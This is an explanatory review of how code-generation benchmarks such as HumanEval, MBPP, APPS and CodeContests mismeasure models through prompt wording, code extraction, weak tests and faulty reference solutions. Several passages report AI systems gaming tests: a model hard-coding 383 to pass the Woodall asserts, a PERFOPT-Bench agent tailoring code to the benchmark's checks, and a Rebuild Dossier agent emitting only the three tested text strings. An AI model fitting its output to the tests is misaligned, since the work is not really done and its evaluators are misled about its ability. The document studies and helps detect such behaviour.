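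GPT-5-mini wrote up to three altered versions of every description. One left out a requirement, another used vaguer words and names, and the third had typing errors and damaged formatting. In HumanEval's `intersperse` task, for instance, the original instruction is to insert a number between every two neighbouring elements of a list. In the version with a missing requirement, the instruction is only to insert the number into the list, although the example still shows where it goes. A second model checked the changes, and three researchers reviewed a sample of 100.

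Ten models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, then wrote one program for each version. The average changes in pass@1, in percentage points, were:

| Change to the description | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One requirement removed | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Vaguer words and names | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| Typing errors and damaged formatting | −1.5 | −0.4 |

Akli and colleagues conclude that missing information hurts the models less on contest problems because they can find it elsewhere in the prompt. This is probably part of the explanation, but the table exaggerates the difference. With the original prompts, the models solved about 73% of HumanEval and 24% of LiveCodeBench, so their LiveCodeBench scores had less room to fall. Removing a requirement lowered scores by about 16% on HumanEval and 4% on LiveCodeBench, relative to the original scores. For GPT-5-mini,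 which did best on both, the losses were about 10% and 8%.

The removed requirements also differed in importance. The missing words in `intersperse` described the main operation, while those in a contest problem might only give the largest possible input, which a correct program may not need to know.

The average changes on LiveCodeBench are small because gains and losses nearly cancel out. With vaguer wording, the average model solved 41 problems it had failed before and failed 43 it had solved before. On HumanEval, it gained 8 tasks and lost 20.

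In one case, removing a requirement led to a correct program. The problem is to find the shortest distance a traveller must cover to visit every city on a road network. The correct answer is twice the total length of the roads, minus the longest path between two cities. Given the full problem, a model subtracted only the longest single road. Without the upper limit on road lengths, it subtracted the longest path and passed. Akli and colleagues think the limit had led the model to a different method. They give similar explanations for other improvements, but the explanations are hard to confirm, because almost any change to a prompt can make a borderline answer right or wrong.

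A model can also infer much of what a function should do from a name like `intersperse`. Akli and colleagues ran HumanEval with vaguer descriptions but the original function names, and then with vaguer names too. Their results imply that the new descriptions lowered scores by 3.9 points on average and the new names by another 3.2. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 95.7% to 96.3% with the new descriptions, but fell to 89.0% when the names also changed. The function's name may also have helped the model in the MBPP experiment with no asserts.

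### Instructions about the answer

Prompts often include instructions that have little to do with the task. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) tested five OpenAI models on 27 versions of each HumanEval+ prompt. The versions combined three output formats (free text, JSON and XML), three roles (none, a developer and a senior developer) and three levels of urgency. The most urgent prompts described a production outage and warned that jobs were at risk.

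| Model | Plain prompt | Worst prompt | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8% | 70.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-4o | 79.3% | 75.0% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.2% | 83.5% | 90.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6% | 84.8% | 90.9% |
| o3-mini | 59.8% | 59.8% | 91.5% |

Depending on the prompts, GPT-4o could appear either better or worse than GPT-4.1-mini. The best and worst of 27 scores will differ somewhat by chance, but probably not by 15 points on the same tasks. For the four models other than o3-mini, the role changed the score by less than 1.7 points on average. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* likewise found that when the prompt had no worked examples, changing the system prompt (the general instructions that precede a user's request) produced few statistically significant gains.

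Jadhav and colleagues emphasise that combined instructions can do worse than their separate effects would predict. Their largest example is GPT-4o-mini with JSON output, the senior role and moderate urgency. The separate effects added up to a gain of 11.6 points, but the model scored 73.2%, which was 12.2 points below the prediction. That is almost the same as its score with the plain prompt, so the combination cancelled the gains but did little harm.

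The result for o3-mini is harder to explain. It scored 59.8% with the plain prompt and at least 77% with every other prompt. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that a fixed output format suits a model that reasons before it answers. Alternatively, their harness may often have failed to find the code in the model's answers to the plain prompt.

### Code extraction and chat replies

Jadhav and colleagues noticed and fixed an extraction problem caused by the JSON prompts. JSON represents a line break inside text as a backslash followed by the letter n. Models sometimes wrote two backslashes, which left a backslash and an n in the extracted code instead of a real line break. Without the fix, almost every program written this way failed.

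HumanEval has a similar difficulty with chat models, because Chen and colleagues designed it for models that continue a text. OpenAI's *human-eval* harness expects only the continuation, without the prompt. EvalScope instead asks a chat model to implement the whole function and extracts the code from any code block. Suppose a model replies with an import line and a complete, correct `solution` function. EvalScope could run this code as it is. But Chen and colleagues cut off the output at the first new line that begins with `def`, which would leave only the import. The function in the prompt would have no code after its description, so it would return `None` and fail.

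Developers' own scripts can therefore give quite different scores from someone else's harness. *dQwen3.5* (2026), a paper on models that generate text by filling in masked words, re-tested four earlier models of this type. Across 18 comparisons on coding and other benchmarks, the new scores typically differed from the published ones by about two points, but two coding scores were more than 13 points lower. Dream-7B fell from 57.9% to 44.5% on HumanEval, and Dream-Coder-7B fell from 75.9% to 62.4% on MBPP. In both cases, the developers' scripts generated or processed the answers differently. Dream-7B's code blocks lowered its score in *Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking*, and the same problem may explain part of its drop here.

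Removing the marks around a code block isn't always enough. *CodeTransBenchmark* (2026), which tests translation between programming languages, found that some models introduce their code with a remark, which a simple extractor leaves in the program. A more flexible, multi-step method gave every model a higher score, but how much each method helped varied by model. Using the same harness for every model can therefore still put some at a disadvantage.

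## Incorrect programs that pass the tests

An incorrect program that passes all the tests is a false positive. Most tasks have far too many valid inputs for unit tests to try them all, so for any set of tests, some incorrect program will pass. For example, a program could store the tested inputs with their expected outputs and return nothing for any other input. A failed test does prove that a program is wrong, provided the test itself is right.

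MBPP's task 11 asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a given letter from a string. One of its three tests removes the letter "l" from "hello" and expects "heo". The letter occurs exactly twice in each test, so removing every occurrence gives the same result. Austin and colleagues found that all the programs their best model wrote for this task removed every occurrence and passed. They then wrote a harder test with the string "hellolloll". The correct result is "helollol", but the model's programs would return "heoo".

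That was an ordinary mistake that the tests happened not to catch. Another of the model's programs seems to copy its answers from the tests. The task is to check whether a number is a Woodall number, which means a number of the form n × 2ⁿ − 1 (1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383, 895 and so on). The asserts in the prompt expect `True` for 383 and `False` for 254 and 200. The model wrote:

```python
def is_woodall(n):
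    result = False
    if n == 383:
        result = True
    return result
```

This program passes, although it gives the wrong answer for every Woodall number except 383. Austin and colleagues say such programs occur only very occasionally. They infer this partly from an experiment in which the model solved nearly as many tasks with one assert in the prompt as with all three.

"Program Synthesis with Large Language Models", which introduced MBPP, estimated how many solutions were false positives by adding harder tests to 50 of the 500 test tasks. The model had solved 33 of the 50 under the original tests, but only 29 once the harder tests were added, so about 12% of the apparent solutions (4 of 33) failed. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 27%.

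The 12% is also a share of tasks, not programs. A task still counted as solved if any of the model's programs passed the harder tests, even if others that had passed the original tests failed. The share of incorrect programs among those that passed the original tests may therefore have been higher than 12%.

### Two rates with the same name

Researchers use "false positive rate" for two different quantities:

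share of incorrect programs that pass = incorrect programs that pass / all incorrect programs

share of passing programs that are incorrect = incorrect programs that pass / all programs that pass

The two can differ enormously, as they do for APPS. Some problems in its test half have only two or three tests, and Hendrycks and colleagues worried that a model might pass these by guessing, especially when the only possible outputs are "YES" and "NO". They therefore read all the programs with which GPT-Neo had passed such problems:

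| | Problems with two tests | Problems with three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Number of problems | 890 | 765 |
| Programs that passed | 12 | 6 |
| Incorrect programs among them | 8 | 1 |
| Share of passing programs that were incorrect | 67% | 17% |
| Share of incorrect programs that passed | 0.9% | 0.1% |

Hendrycks and colleagues report only the rates in the last row. For problems with two tests, they divide the 8 false positives by 886, which is all 890 problems minus the 4 that GPT-Neo solved correctly. They conclude that the tests add less noise than most naturally annotated datasets contain. But a reader who sees that GPT-Neo passed a two-test problem needs a different rate, the share of passing solutions that are correct, which is 4 of 12, or one in three. GPT-Neo passed 56 of the 5,000 test problems. If these 18 are among them, at least 9 of the 56 solutions are wrong.

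Only a few of GPT-Neo's hundreds of incorrect programs passed (0.9%), but it wrote even fewer correct ones, so 67% of the programs that passed were incorrect. If a better model solved half of the 890 problems and its incorrect programs also passed 0.9% of the time, about 4 of its 449 passing programs would be incorrect, and both rates would be 0.9%. A better model's mistakes are probably subtler, though, and would pass more often.

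Papers that compare sets of tests usually report the share of incorrect programs that the tests reject. *AetherCode* (2025), a contest benchmark, calls this the true negative rate. It measures how well the tests catch mistakes, but readers can't judge from it alone how far to trust a model's score.

### How more attempts add false positives

Li and colleagues, who built AlphaCode, measured the share of passing programs that were incorrect. For each dataset they picked 50 problems at random from those that their one-billion-parameter model had solved, and examined one passing program for each by hand. Their own dataset, CodeContests, appears twice, before and after they improved its tests:

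| Dataset | Tests per problem | Programs sampled per problem | Incorrect | Incorrect or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.77 | 200 | 30% | – |
| APPS | 20.99 | 10,000 | 60% | 70% |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 1,000,000 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final version | 203.7 | 1,000,000 | 4% | 46% |

The number of programs sampled has a large effect on these figures. In a simplified example, a model attempts 100 problems. On 20 of them, half of its programs are correct and no incorrect program passes the tests. On the other 80, all of its programs are incorrect, but one in a thousand passes.

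| Programs per problem | Problems with a correct program | Problems passed only by mistake | Share of solved problems that are false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.08 | 0.8% |
| 200 | 20 | 14.5 | 42% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 80 | 80% |

Every row uses the same tests and the same model. As the model writes more programs, it runs out of problems it can really solve, but each extra program is another chance to pass the tests for one of the others with incorrect code. Since Li and colleagues sampled 50 times as many programs per problem for APPS as for HumanEval, the gap between 60% and 30% doesn't show that APPS has worse tests. Neither figure applies to a strong model that writes one program per task.

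A sample of 50 is also small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide: about 46% to 72% for APPS, 19% to 44% for HumanEval, and 1% to 14% for the final version of CodeContests, where 4% means two incorrect programs.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* studies the same effect on HumanEval. A model keeps writing programs until one passes the original tests, and the larger set of tests in HumanEval+ then determines whether that program is correct. The share of false positives rises with the number of attempts, even though each attempt is independent of the ones before. This happens because the model usually writes a passing program for an easy task within a few attempts, so the tasks that need many are mostly hard ones, on which a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

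For Llama 3.1 8B, the paper classes 58% of the tasks as easy and 42% as hard. The model's programs were correct 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% on hard ones, and a quarter of its incorrect programs passed the original tests. If incorrect programs pass at the same rate on both kinds of task, about 4% of the passing programs on easy tasks are incorrect, compared with 63% on hard tasks. After one attempt per task, 16% of all passing programs would then be incorrect. If the model kept trying until it had a passing program for every task, 28% would be incorrect.

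### Programs that are correct but too slow

A program that gives the right answer for every input still isn't a valid solution to a contest problem if it exceeds the time limit on the largest allowed inputs.

The example that Hendrycks and colleagues print as a success on APPS is too slow for the longest inputs the problem allows. The problem gives a string of up to 65,000 digits and asks how many of its substrings, or unbroken stretches of digits, form an even number. A GPT-2 model wrote a program that converts every substring to a number and checks whether it is even. A string of n digits has n(n + 1)/2 substrings, which is about 2.1 billion for 65,000 digits. Even at ten million substrings a second, the program would take three and a half minutes, and the real time would be far longer because many of the numbers have tens of thousands of digits.

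It isn't necessary to look at the substrings at all. A number is even if its last digit is even, and exactly i substrings end at the i-th digit. The program only has to add up the positions of the even digits:

```python
n = int(input())
s = input()
print(sum(i + 1 for i in range(n) if int(s[i]) % 2 == 0))
```

The slow program passed all 18 tests, so the tests probably contained only short strings. One likely reason is that Codeforces, one of the sources of APPS, cuts off test cases longer than about 400 characters when it displays them. Li and colleagues ran into this limit when they collected CodeContests. Copying the visible tests from the site therefore misses the large inputs, which expose slow programs.

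Li and colleagues reduced the share of incorrect programs among those that passed the CodeContests tests from 62% to 4%, partly by generating more tests. They made small random changes to existing inputs, such as adding one to a number or swapping two characters, and kept a new input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output for it. They also dropped evaluation problems that had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or whose expected outputs were all the same. Another 42% of the programs that passed were correct but too slow. The random changes barely alter an input's length, so they don't produce the long tests that can expose slow programs.

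Most HumanEval tasks have no stated time limit, so it is less clear when a slow solution should fail. HumanEval+ bases the limit on the reference solution's running time. By default, a program gets four times that long or one second, whichever is longer, according to the instructions for EvalPlus, the tool that runs HumanEval+.

### How EvalPlus generates tests

Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus to add tests to existing benchmarks automatically. They illustrate the need for it with HumanEval's task 58, which asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program worked roughly like this:

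```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The first line gives the right answer, but the second turns it back into a set, and Python sets have no guaranteed order. Small numbers often come out in ascending order anyway, so the program passed the original tests. When both lists are [6, 8, 1], it can return [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8].

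Liu and colleagues first asked ChatGPT for inputs like this. Each prompt contained the reference solution, a few existing test inputs and an instruction to think of difficult cases. Three prompts produced about 30 seed inputs per task. A language model is useful because some tasks need inputs with a particular structure, such as a palindrome, which random generation would rarely produce.

Asking ChatGPT for thousands of inputs would have been slow and expensive, so the tool makes the rest by type-aware mutation. It picks an input at random and changes it in a way that suits its type. It adds 1 to a number or subtracts 1 from it, and removes, repeats or replaces part of a string. In a list, it can remove, repeat or insert an item, or change one according to that item's type. From [6, 8, 1] it might make [6, 9, 1] and then [6, 9, 1, 1]. Each valid new input joins the pool, so later mutations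 can build on it. Liu and colleagues aimed for 1,000 additional inputs per task and allowed an hour per task.

Some mutated inputs, such as a negative length, make no sense for the task. A correct program might crash or return anything on such an input, so testing it there would be unfair. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote contracts for 83 of the 164 tasks. Contracts are conditions that every input must meet, such as `assert n > 0`, and the tool discards inputs that break them.

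Finally, EvalPlus runs the model's program and the reference solution on each remaining input and compares the outputs. Nobody has to work out the expected results by hand, but any mistake in the reference becomes a mistake in the tests. Liu and colleagues found errors in more than 10% of HumanEval's reference solutions, so they rewrote and tested all the solutions before using them.

### What the extra tests changed

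The result, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 tests per task, about 80 times as many as HumanEval. Liu and colleagues ran 26 models on both versions. Four of their results, as pass@1 in percent, were:

| Model | HumanEval, greedy | HumanEval+, greedy | HumanEval, sampled | HumanEval+, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 | – | – |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 | 69.4 | 62.5 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2 | 64.6 | 61.6 | 54.5 |
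| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3 | 67.1 | 71.6 | 67.0 |

About 14% of GPT-4's accepted programs (20 of 145) failed the new tests. Li and colleagues found about twice that rate, 30%, on HumanEval with a much weaker model and 200 attempts per task.

Liu and colleagues also emphasise that, with greedy decoding, the open models WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama did no better than ChatGPT on HumanEval but overtook it on HumanEval+. WizardCoder-CodeLlama's lead was just two tasks. Their sampled results weaken this finding, because Phind-CodeLlama was already ahead of ChatGPT on the original tests and WizardCoder-CodeLlama stayed behind on both versions. The sampled comparison isn't quite even, since they sampled ChatGPT only at temperature 0.8 but chose the best of four temperatures for the open models.

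The extra tests had less effect on some scores that allow many attempts. CodeLlama 34B lost about 17% of its sampled pass@1 but only 6% of its pass@100. Pass@100 on HumanEval+ counts a task as solved if any of a hundred programs passes the new tests, even if others pass only the original ones. The smaller drop is therefore consistent with the finding that more attempts produce more false positives. Someone with only the original tests might still pick one of the incorrect programs that pass them.

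*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* found that weaker models produce more false positives. This isn't obvious from Liu and colleagues' greedy results, in which Vicuna 7B, a weak model, lost only one of the 19 tasks it had solved. The results probably differ because the two papers weight tasks differently. A weak model with one attempt per task passes mostly easy tasks, where the original tests are often good enough. The resampling paper gives each task equal weight, including hard ones that the model passes only after many attempts.

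The paper also shows that weak tests are common. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks it analysed, more than a tenth of the programs that passed the original tests failed the new ones. In one of these tasks, the function has to return the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also converted them to integers, so 2.5 would become 2. The original tests used only integers, so they did not reveal the mistake.

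Most of the 764 tests per task turned out to be unnecessary. Liu and colleagues tried to find a much smaller set that would catch nearly as many mistakes:

| How they chose the tests | Tests per task | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval tests | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Cover every branch of the reference solution | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Catch small faults inserted into the reference solution | 11.4 | 82.9% |
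| Catch other models' incorrect programs | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| All three methods combined | 16.1 | 78.0% |
| All HumanEval+ tests | 764.1 | 76.2% |

Sixteen well-chosen tests did almost as well as 764. Choosing tests to cover every branch, so that they run every path after each `if` in the reference solution, helped least. Code coverage is a weak measure of test quality for HumanEval because a test can run a line of code without exposing the mistake in it, although *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) suggests it as one objective measure.

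HumanEval+ can still miss mistakes that appear only on unusual inputs. Repeatedly adding 1 to ordinary numbers, or subtracting 1 from them, is unlikely to reach the largest values a program must handle unless a seed input is already close to them. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), which re-checks a collection of correct and deliberately faulty programs, found 22 cases in which the only defect appeared at a numeric limit. Of the 164 faulty programs for HumanEval tasks, 12 passed the tests released with the collection.

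The same audit found a simpler cause of false positives. The collection's verification step loaded each MBPP program but never ran its asserts, so it approved 252 programs that all failed when the researchers ran the asserts.

### Newer ways to find incorrect programs

Some incorrect programs pass even the tests on contest websites. *Codehacks* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with 541,552 accepted solutions to 939 contest problems. Additional random tests exposed at least one incorrect solution for 43.1% of the problems. (*Codehacks* calls these incorrect solutions "false negatives", but the usual term is "false positives".) There was an average of about 577 solutions per problem, so a problem can be in the 43.1% even if nearly all its accepted solutions are correct.

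Recent work on contest problems has focused on choosing better tests. *CodeContests+* (2025) rebuilt the tests for CodeContests and judged programs more accurately with a quarter as many tests. Part of the gain came from removing faulty tests. *AutoCode* (2025) generates every possible small input for some problems, along with very large random inputs and inputs designed to defeat common shortcuts or slow methods. The large inputs and those aimed at slow methods address the problem that remained in AlphaCode's dataset, where programs that were too slow could still pass.

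Tests that catch most incorrect programs can still miss some on most problems. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) combines human expertise with a language model to write tests. These tests caught 90.62% of incorrect programs, but they caught every incorrect program for only 32.58% of the problems. A model that makes many attempts at a problem can pass if the tests miss just one of its incorrect programs.

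*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) instead aims each test at a particular program. An AI agent reads the program, guesses where it might fail and tests that guess on a small input. It then writes code that generates a full-size test, for example one with numbers too large for the program's variables. A separate program, the validator, checks that the input obeys the problem's rules, and a verified solution supplies the expected output.

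On 1,000 contest problems with ordinary grading, the CodeContests tests rejected 76% of incorrect programs and the *CodeContests+* tests rejected 86%. Adding the agent's tests raised this to 96%. The agent made its tests by trying to break programs that the *CodeContests+* tests had wrongly accepted. If the evaluation included those programs, some of the improvement was guaranteed.

The new tests lowered the pass@1 of the models that Shi and colleagues evaluated by 1.7 to 3.5 percentage points. GPT-5-Mini moved ahead of Gemini-3.0-Flash, but the two were only 0.2 points apart both before and after. These drops are small compared with GPT-4's on HumanEval+, and the better tests did not much change how the models compare. Shi and colleagues note that the agent can still miss subtle errors, and that finding programs that use too much time or memory remains difficult.

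*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) compared a coding agent with five other sources of tests, including a generator in the style of EvalPlus, on 41 Codeforces problems published in 2026, after the training cut-off of the agent's model. Every program had already passed the sample tests from the problem descriptions. The agent's inputs rejected the largest share of the programs, however many test inputs were allowed.

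### Programs that fit only the tests

Better tests also make it harder for a model to pass with special cases, as the Woodall program did with the asserts in its prompt. Researchers have seen similar behaviour in some newer benchmarks, where agents can examine much more of how the grading works.

*PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) asks agents to make existing programs run faster. In one case, an agent worked out how the benchmark checked its program and tailored the code to those checks instead of improving it for the intended range of inputs. The paper notes that tuning a program for one fixed workload can be sound engineering. Whether this counts as cheating therefore depends on whether the benchmark is meant to measure performance on that workload or a more general ability.

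In *Rebuild Dossier* (2026), an agent had to rebuild an interactive app, but one test checked only that three fixed pieces of text appeared on the page. The agent produced a page with that text and no working features. *Rebuild Dossier* attributes the fault to the test, on the view that the agent did what it was given to do. Such a false positive doesn't show that the model was unable to build the app or that it intended to deceive anyone.

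*TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, searches a program for values that also appear in the tests. A person then has to judge each match, because common values such as 0 are usually harmless. The method also checks suspicious special cases by changing the input slightly. For example, the Woodall program would fail if 383 were replaced with 895, the next Woodall number.

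## Correct programs that fail the tests

A false negative is a program that reasonably meets the task description but fails a test. The fault may lie in the reference solution, the tests, the description or the way the harness compares results. People can disagree about what a vague description means, so false negatives are harder to count than false positives.

### Faulty reference solutions in HumanEval

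While building HumanEval+, Liu and colleagues wrote their own solution to every task and compared its outputs with those of the original. They found defects in 18 of the 164 original reference solutions (11%). Five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, ten had logic errors, and three were slow even on reasonably sized inputs.

One of the ten logic errors is in task 124, which asks for a function that checks whether a date is valid. The reference rejects a date whenever this condition is true:

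```python
month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30
```

The condition should reject day 31 only in the four months that have 30 days. But Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so it reads the condition like this:

```python
(month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1) or day > 30
```

The check `day > 30` therefore applies to every month. For 12-31-1999, the part in brackets is false because December is not in the list, but 31 is greater than 30, so the function returns `False`. It rejects the 31st of all the other months too. Brackets around `day < 1 or day > 30` would fix this line.

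The mistake had no effect on HumanEval scores. The harness doesn't run the reference when it grades a program, because the expected answers are already in the tests. None of the original tests for this task includes a valid date on the 31st, which the reference would wrongly reject, so a correct date checker and the reference both pass.

A faulty reference becomes a problem when someone uses it to produce new tests, as EvalPlus does. With the original reference, the expected output for 12-31-1999 would have been `False`, and every correct program would have failed that test. A slow reference would have let slow programs pass, because EvalPlus would have derived too generous a time limit from it.

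HumanEval+ has rewritten reference solutions, but the EvalPlus release log still lists later corrections to nearly 20 of its tasks, mostly to their references, inputs or input conditions. Task 32 appears in the log under three releases.

### Faulty tests and descriptions in MBPP

All of MBPP's reference solutions pass their own tests, but some tests expect things that nobody could work out from the description. *MHPP* attributes 18.82% of the errors in its analysis of strong models on MBPP to the tasks themselves. Unclear descriptions account for 10.59%, and missing requirements or incorrect tests for 8.23%. These percentages fit 16 out of 85 errors. The paper prints nine examples from GPT-4. In one of them, the function has to find the missing number in a sorted list, and the last of its three tests is:

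```python
assert find_missing([1,2,3,5,6,7], 5) == 4
```

*MHPP* attributes the failure to the description, which doesn't explain the second argument. In the first two tests the argument is the length of the list, but in the last test the list has six elements and the argument is 5. GPT-4's program uses the argument to calculate what the complete list should add up to, then subtracts the actual sum. It returns −3, but would return the correct answer, 4, if the test gave the length as 6. The reference solution passes only because it finds the gap before it reaches the end of the list.

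Another task asks for the perimeter of a cylinder, which has no perimeter in the usual sense. For a diameter of 2 and a height of 4, the tests expect 12, the perimeter of the cylinder's rectangular outline when seen from the side. GPT-4 added the circumference of the base to twice the height and got about 14.3. *MHPP* suggests that the task lost a formula or picture from its source.

Some descriptions have two sensible readings. In one problem, the program must return the product of the "non-repeated" elements of a list, which could mean only the elements that occur once, or each different element counted once. Both readings give 6 for [1, 1, 2, 3]. For a longer list in the tests, the first reading gives 126 and the second gives 2,520, the expected answer. GPT-4 chose the first reading, so its program failed the test.

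A program can also fail because the tests expect an unusual signature. One function has to check whether any three numbers in a list add up to a given sum. Its tests pass a fourth argument, always 0, which the reference solution uses to count the numbers chosen so far. GPT-4's function takes three arguments, so the call stops with an error.

GPT-4's prompts in this analysis probably did not include the asserts. In one task the asserts call a function with the misspelt name `rearange_string`, and GPT-4 spelled the name correctly and so failed. With the asserts in the prompt, it would probably have copied the misspelling. The 18.82% may therefore be too high for MBPP's usual prompt, which shows the function's name, its arguments and a few expected results.

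Exact comparisons can reject correct results too. Python stores most decimals approximately, so `0.1 + 0.2 == 0.3` is false. Austin and colleagues found MBPP tests that compared decimals exactly, and others that required a list to be in a particular order when the order didn't matter. They replaced some of the list comparisons with comparisons of sets, which ignore order.

HumanEval seems to have fewer unclear descriptions. Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fault in our Stars*, checked a random sample of 132 prompts and judged that 1.5% were unclear and 1.5% contained a wrong example, about two prompts each. The example they print as wrong seems correct. It shows a blank line as the result of a call that should return `None`, and Python's interactive prompt displays nothing for `None`.

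Siddiq and colleagues also corrected the prompts, mostly their spelling and formatting, and found no consistent effect on five models' scores. This is weak evidence that the faults were harmless, because the harness may have been rejecting many correct programs for other reasons. GPT-3.5 passed 24.9% of the time with the original prompts, whereas Liu and colleagues measured 69.4% for ChatGPT.

### What happened when researchers repaired MBPP

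Austin and colleagues' edited version of MBPP gives some idea of how much these faults lower scores. They compared the original and edited versions of 100 tasks. They had changed the description in 56 and the tests in 30, and 71 had at least one of these changes. Their largest model's score rose from 63% to 79% with the edited versions, and the models with 8 and 68 billion parameters gained 10 and 13 percentage points.

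Some of this gain was chance. The largest model solved 16 tasks only in the edited version, and about two of these had no edits at all. Across the three models, Austin and colleagues examined 38 tasks that a model had solved in only one version:

| What the editors had changed | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Description only | 15 |
| Tests only | 7 |
| Both | 7 |
| Neither | 9 |

Most of the edited descriptions were more detailed. One, for instance, had an added instruction to flatten a nested list before adding up its numbers. Such an edit can make an unfair task fair, but it also gives the model more information about how to solve it. The edits corrected an error in a test or made a comparison less strict in at most seven of the 38 tasks. The 16-point gain therefore probably overstates how many tasks the model had failed only because of faulty tests.

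MBPP+ has also needed repairs. In April 2024 its maintainers removed 21 broken tasks, leaving 378, and told users to expect scores about 4 percentage points higher. A model that had solved 72% of the original 399 tasks, but none of the broken ones, would now score 76%. Scores from before and after the change are not comparable. In June 2024 the maintainers improved the reference solutions for three more tasks.

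The edited version of MBPP still contains mistakes. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, had Claude Opus 4.5 write alternative solutions to all 427 edited tasks, and in the process found bugs in six of them (229, 438, 461, 579, 769 and 802), either in the function or in the tests. Going by their task numbers, three of the six are among the 257 edited test tasks. The study was not an audit of the benchmark, so there may be more bugs.

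### Several valid answers but only one stored answer

APPS may reject correct programs even though its tests come from busy contest sites. Many people submit solutions to these sites and would complain if a site rejected a correct one, but that is a reason to trust the site's own judging system, and a dataset may copy the tests without the rest of that system.

Suppose a problem asks for any two positive whole numbers that add up to n. For n = 10, the stored output might be "3 7". The APPS harness would accept "7 3", because it ignores the order of words on a line, but it would reject "4 6". Contest sites handle such problems with a special judge (or checker), a program that tests whether an output meets the problem's conditions. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) leaves out every problem that needs one. *FixEval* (2022), a dataset of program repairs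 that uses tests from AtCoder, also removes problems with many valid outputs, and it accepts decimal answers that differ slightly from the stored ones.

These problems are not rare. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) uses 39 problems from USACO, an American programming contest, and six (15%) allow several valid outputs. The USACO website provides the tests and official solutions but not the checkers, so the researchers had to write their own for these six. Comparing outputs with the published ones could have failed correct programs on all six.

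The best evidence on how often this affects a benchmark comes from CodeContests, the dataset that Li and colleagues built for AlphaCode, which includes human solutions that are supposed to be correct. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) ran these solutions against the tests for the 122 test-set problems that had Python 3 solutions. For 35 problems (29%), at least one supposedly correct solution failed. Some of these problems allow several outputs, but their tests accept only one. For others, Li and colleagues created extra tests through random changes that produced invalid inputs, on which correct programs can behave differently.

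The 29% figure doesn't directly apply to APPS. APPS took its tests from websites and added none made by random changes, so only the problem of several valid outputs clearly applies to it. *Large Language Monkeys* doesn't say how many of the 35 cases this problem explains. The figure is also a share of problems, not programs, and most correct programs for a given problem may still pass. But APPS and CodeContests both include problems from Codeforces, which uses special judges, and the APPS harness compares each output with a stored one. APPS therefore very probably has false negatives, although their number is unknown.

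Accepting more outputs can let incorrect programs pass. Li and colleagues assumed that a problem had more than one valid answer if correct human solutions gave at least five different outputs for the same test, or if two different outputs each came from at least two solutions. They also considered accepting any output that a human solution had produced. This reduced false negatives but led to significantly more false positives, perhaps because some of the human solutions were wrong.

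Slow programs are a borderline case. Failing them is fair if the problem sets the time limit, but in APPS the limit depends on the test harness, so a program fast enough for the contest could still fail.

### The highest score a model should reach

If a fraction f of the tasks rejects every reasonable program, a model that writes only reasonable programs can score at most

highest score = 1 − f

The ceiling on scores for the first version of MBPP+ would be 94.7% if no reasonable program could pass any of its 21 broken tasks. For MBPP's 257 edited test tasks, it would be 98.8% if the same were true of the three faulty ones. Based on *MHPP*'s figures, the ceiling for the original test set would be about 97%, but only if the 85 errors were all of GPT-4's failures on the 500 tasks.

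When a model scores close to 100%, faulty tasks can make up a large part of its failures. A model that fails 10 of the 257 edited tasks scores 96.1%, but if three of those 10 are faulty, nearly a third of its failures come from errors in the tasks rather than in its programs.

The ceiling also depends on the prompt and the number of attempts. A model that sees MBPP's asserts can infer the formula the tests use for the perimeter of a cylinder and pass without having seen the task before. In a contest problem with several valid answers, a correct program may happen to print the stored one. *Large Language Monkeys* compares this to rolling dice, since a model with more attempts is more likely to print the stored answer at least once.

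A score above the ceiling therefore means the model has matched some of the benchmark's mistakes. If it was given only the words "perimeter of a cylinder" and wrote `2*(diameter+height)`, it could have made a lucky guess, but it may well have memorised the answer from its training data. Fine-tuning can also teach a model these mistakes if the tests it learns to pass are wrong. Two of the six faulty tasks that Spiesberger and colleagues found, 769 and 802, belong to the part of MBPP meant for fine-tuning.

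## Whether the model had already seen the tasks

A model can also pass a benchmark task's tests by repeating a solution that was in its training data. Its score is then weak evidence of how it would do on a new task. Researchers call this problem contamination, which means that the training data included benchmark tasks, their solutions or close equivalents.

An exact copy contains the task word for word, apart from formatting. A near copy has small changes, such as a renamed variable or a reworded sentence. A semantic duplicate can look different, but a model that learns to solve it can also solve the benchmark task. For the toy vowel counter, an exact copy would be the same prompt and solution in someone's GitHub project, and a near copy might call the function `vowel_total`. A semantic duplicate would be an exercise that asks how many characters in a text belong to a given set, because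 its solution counts vowels when that set is the vowels.

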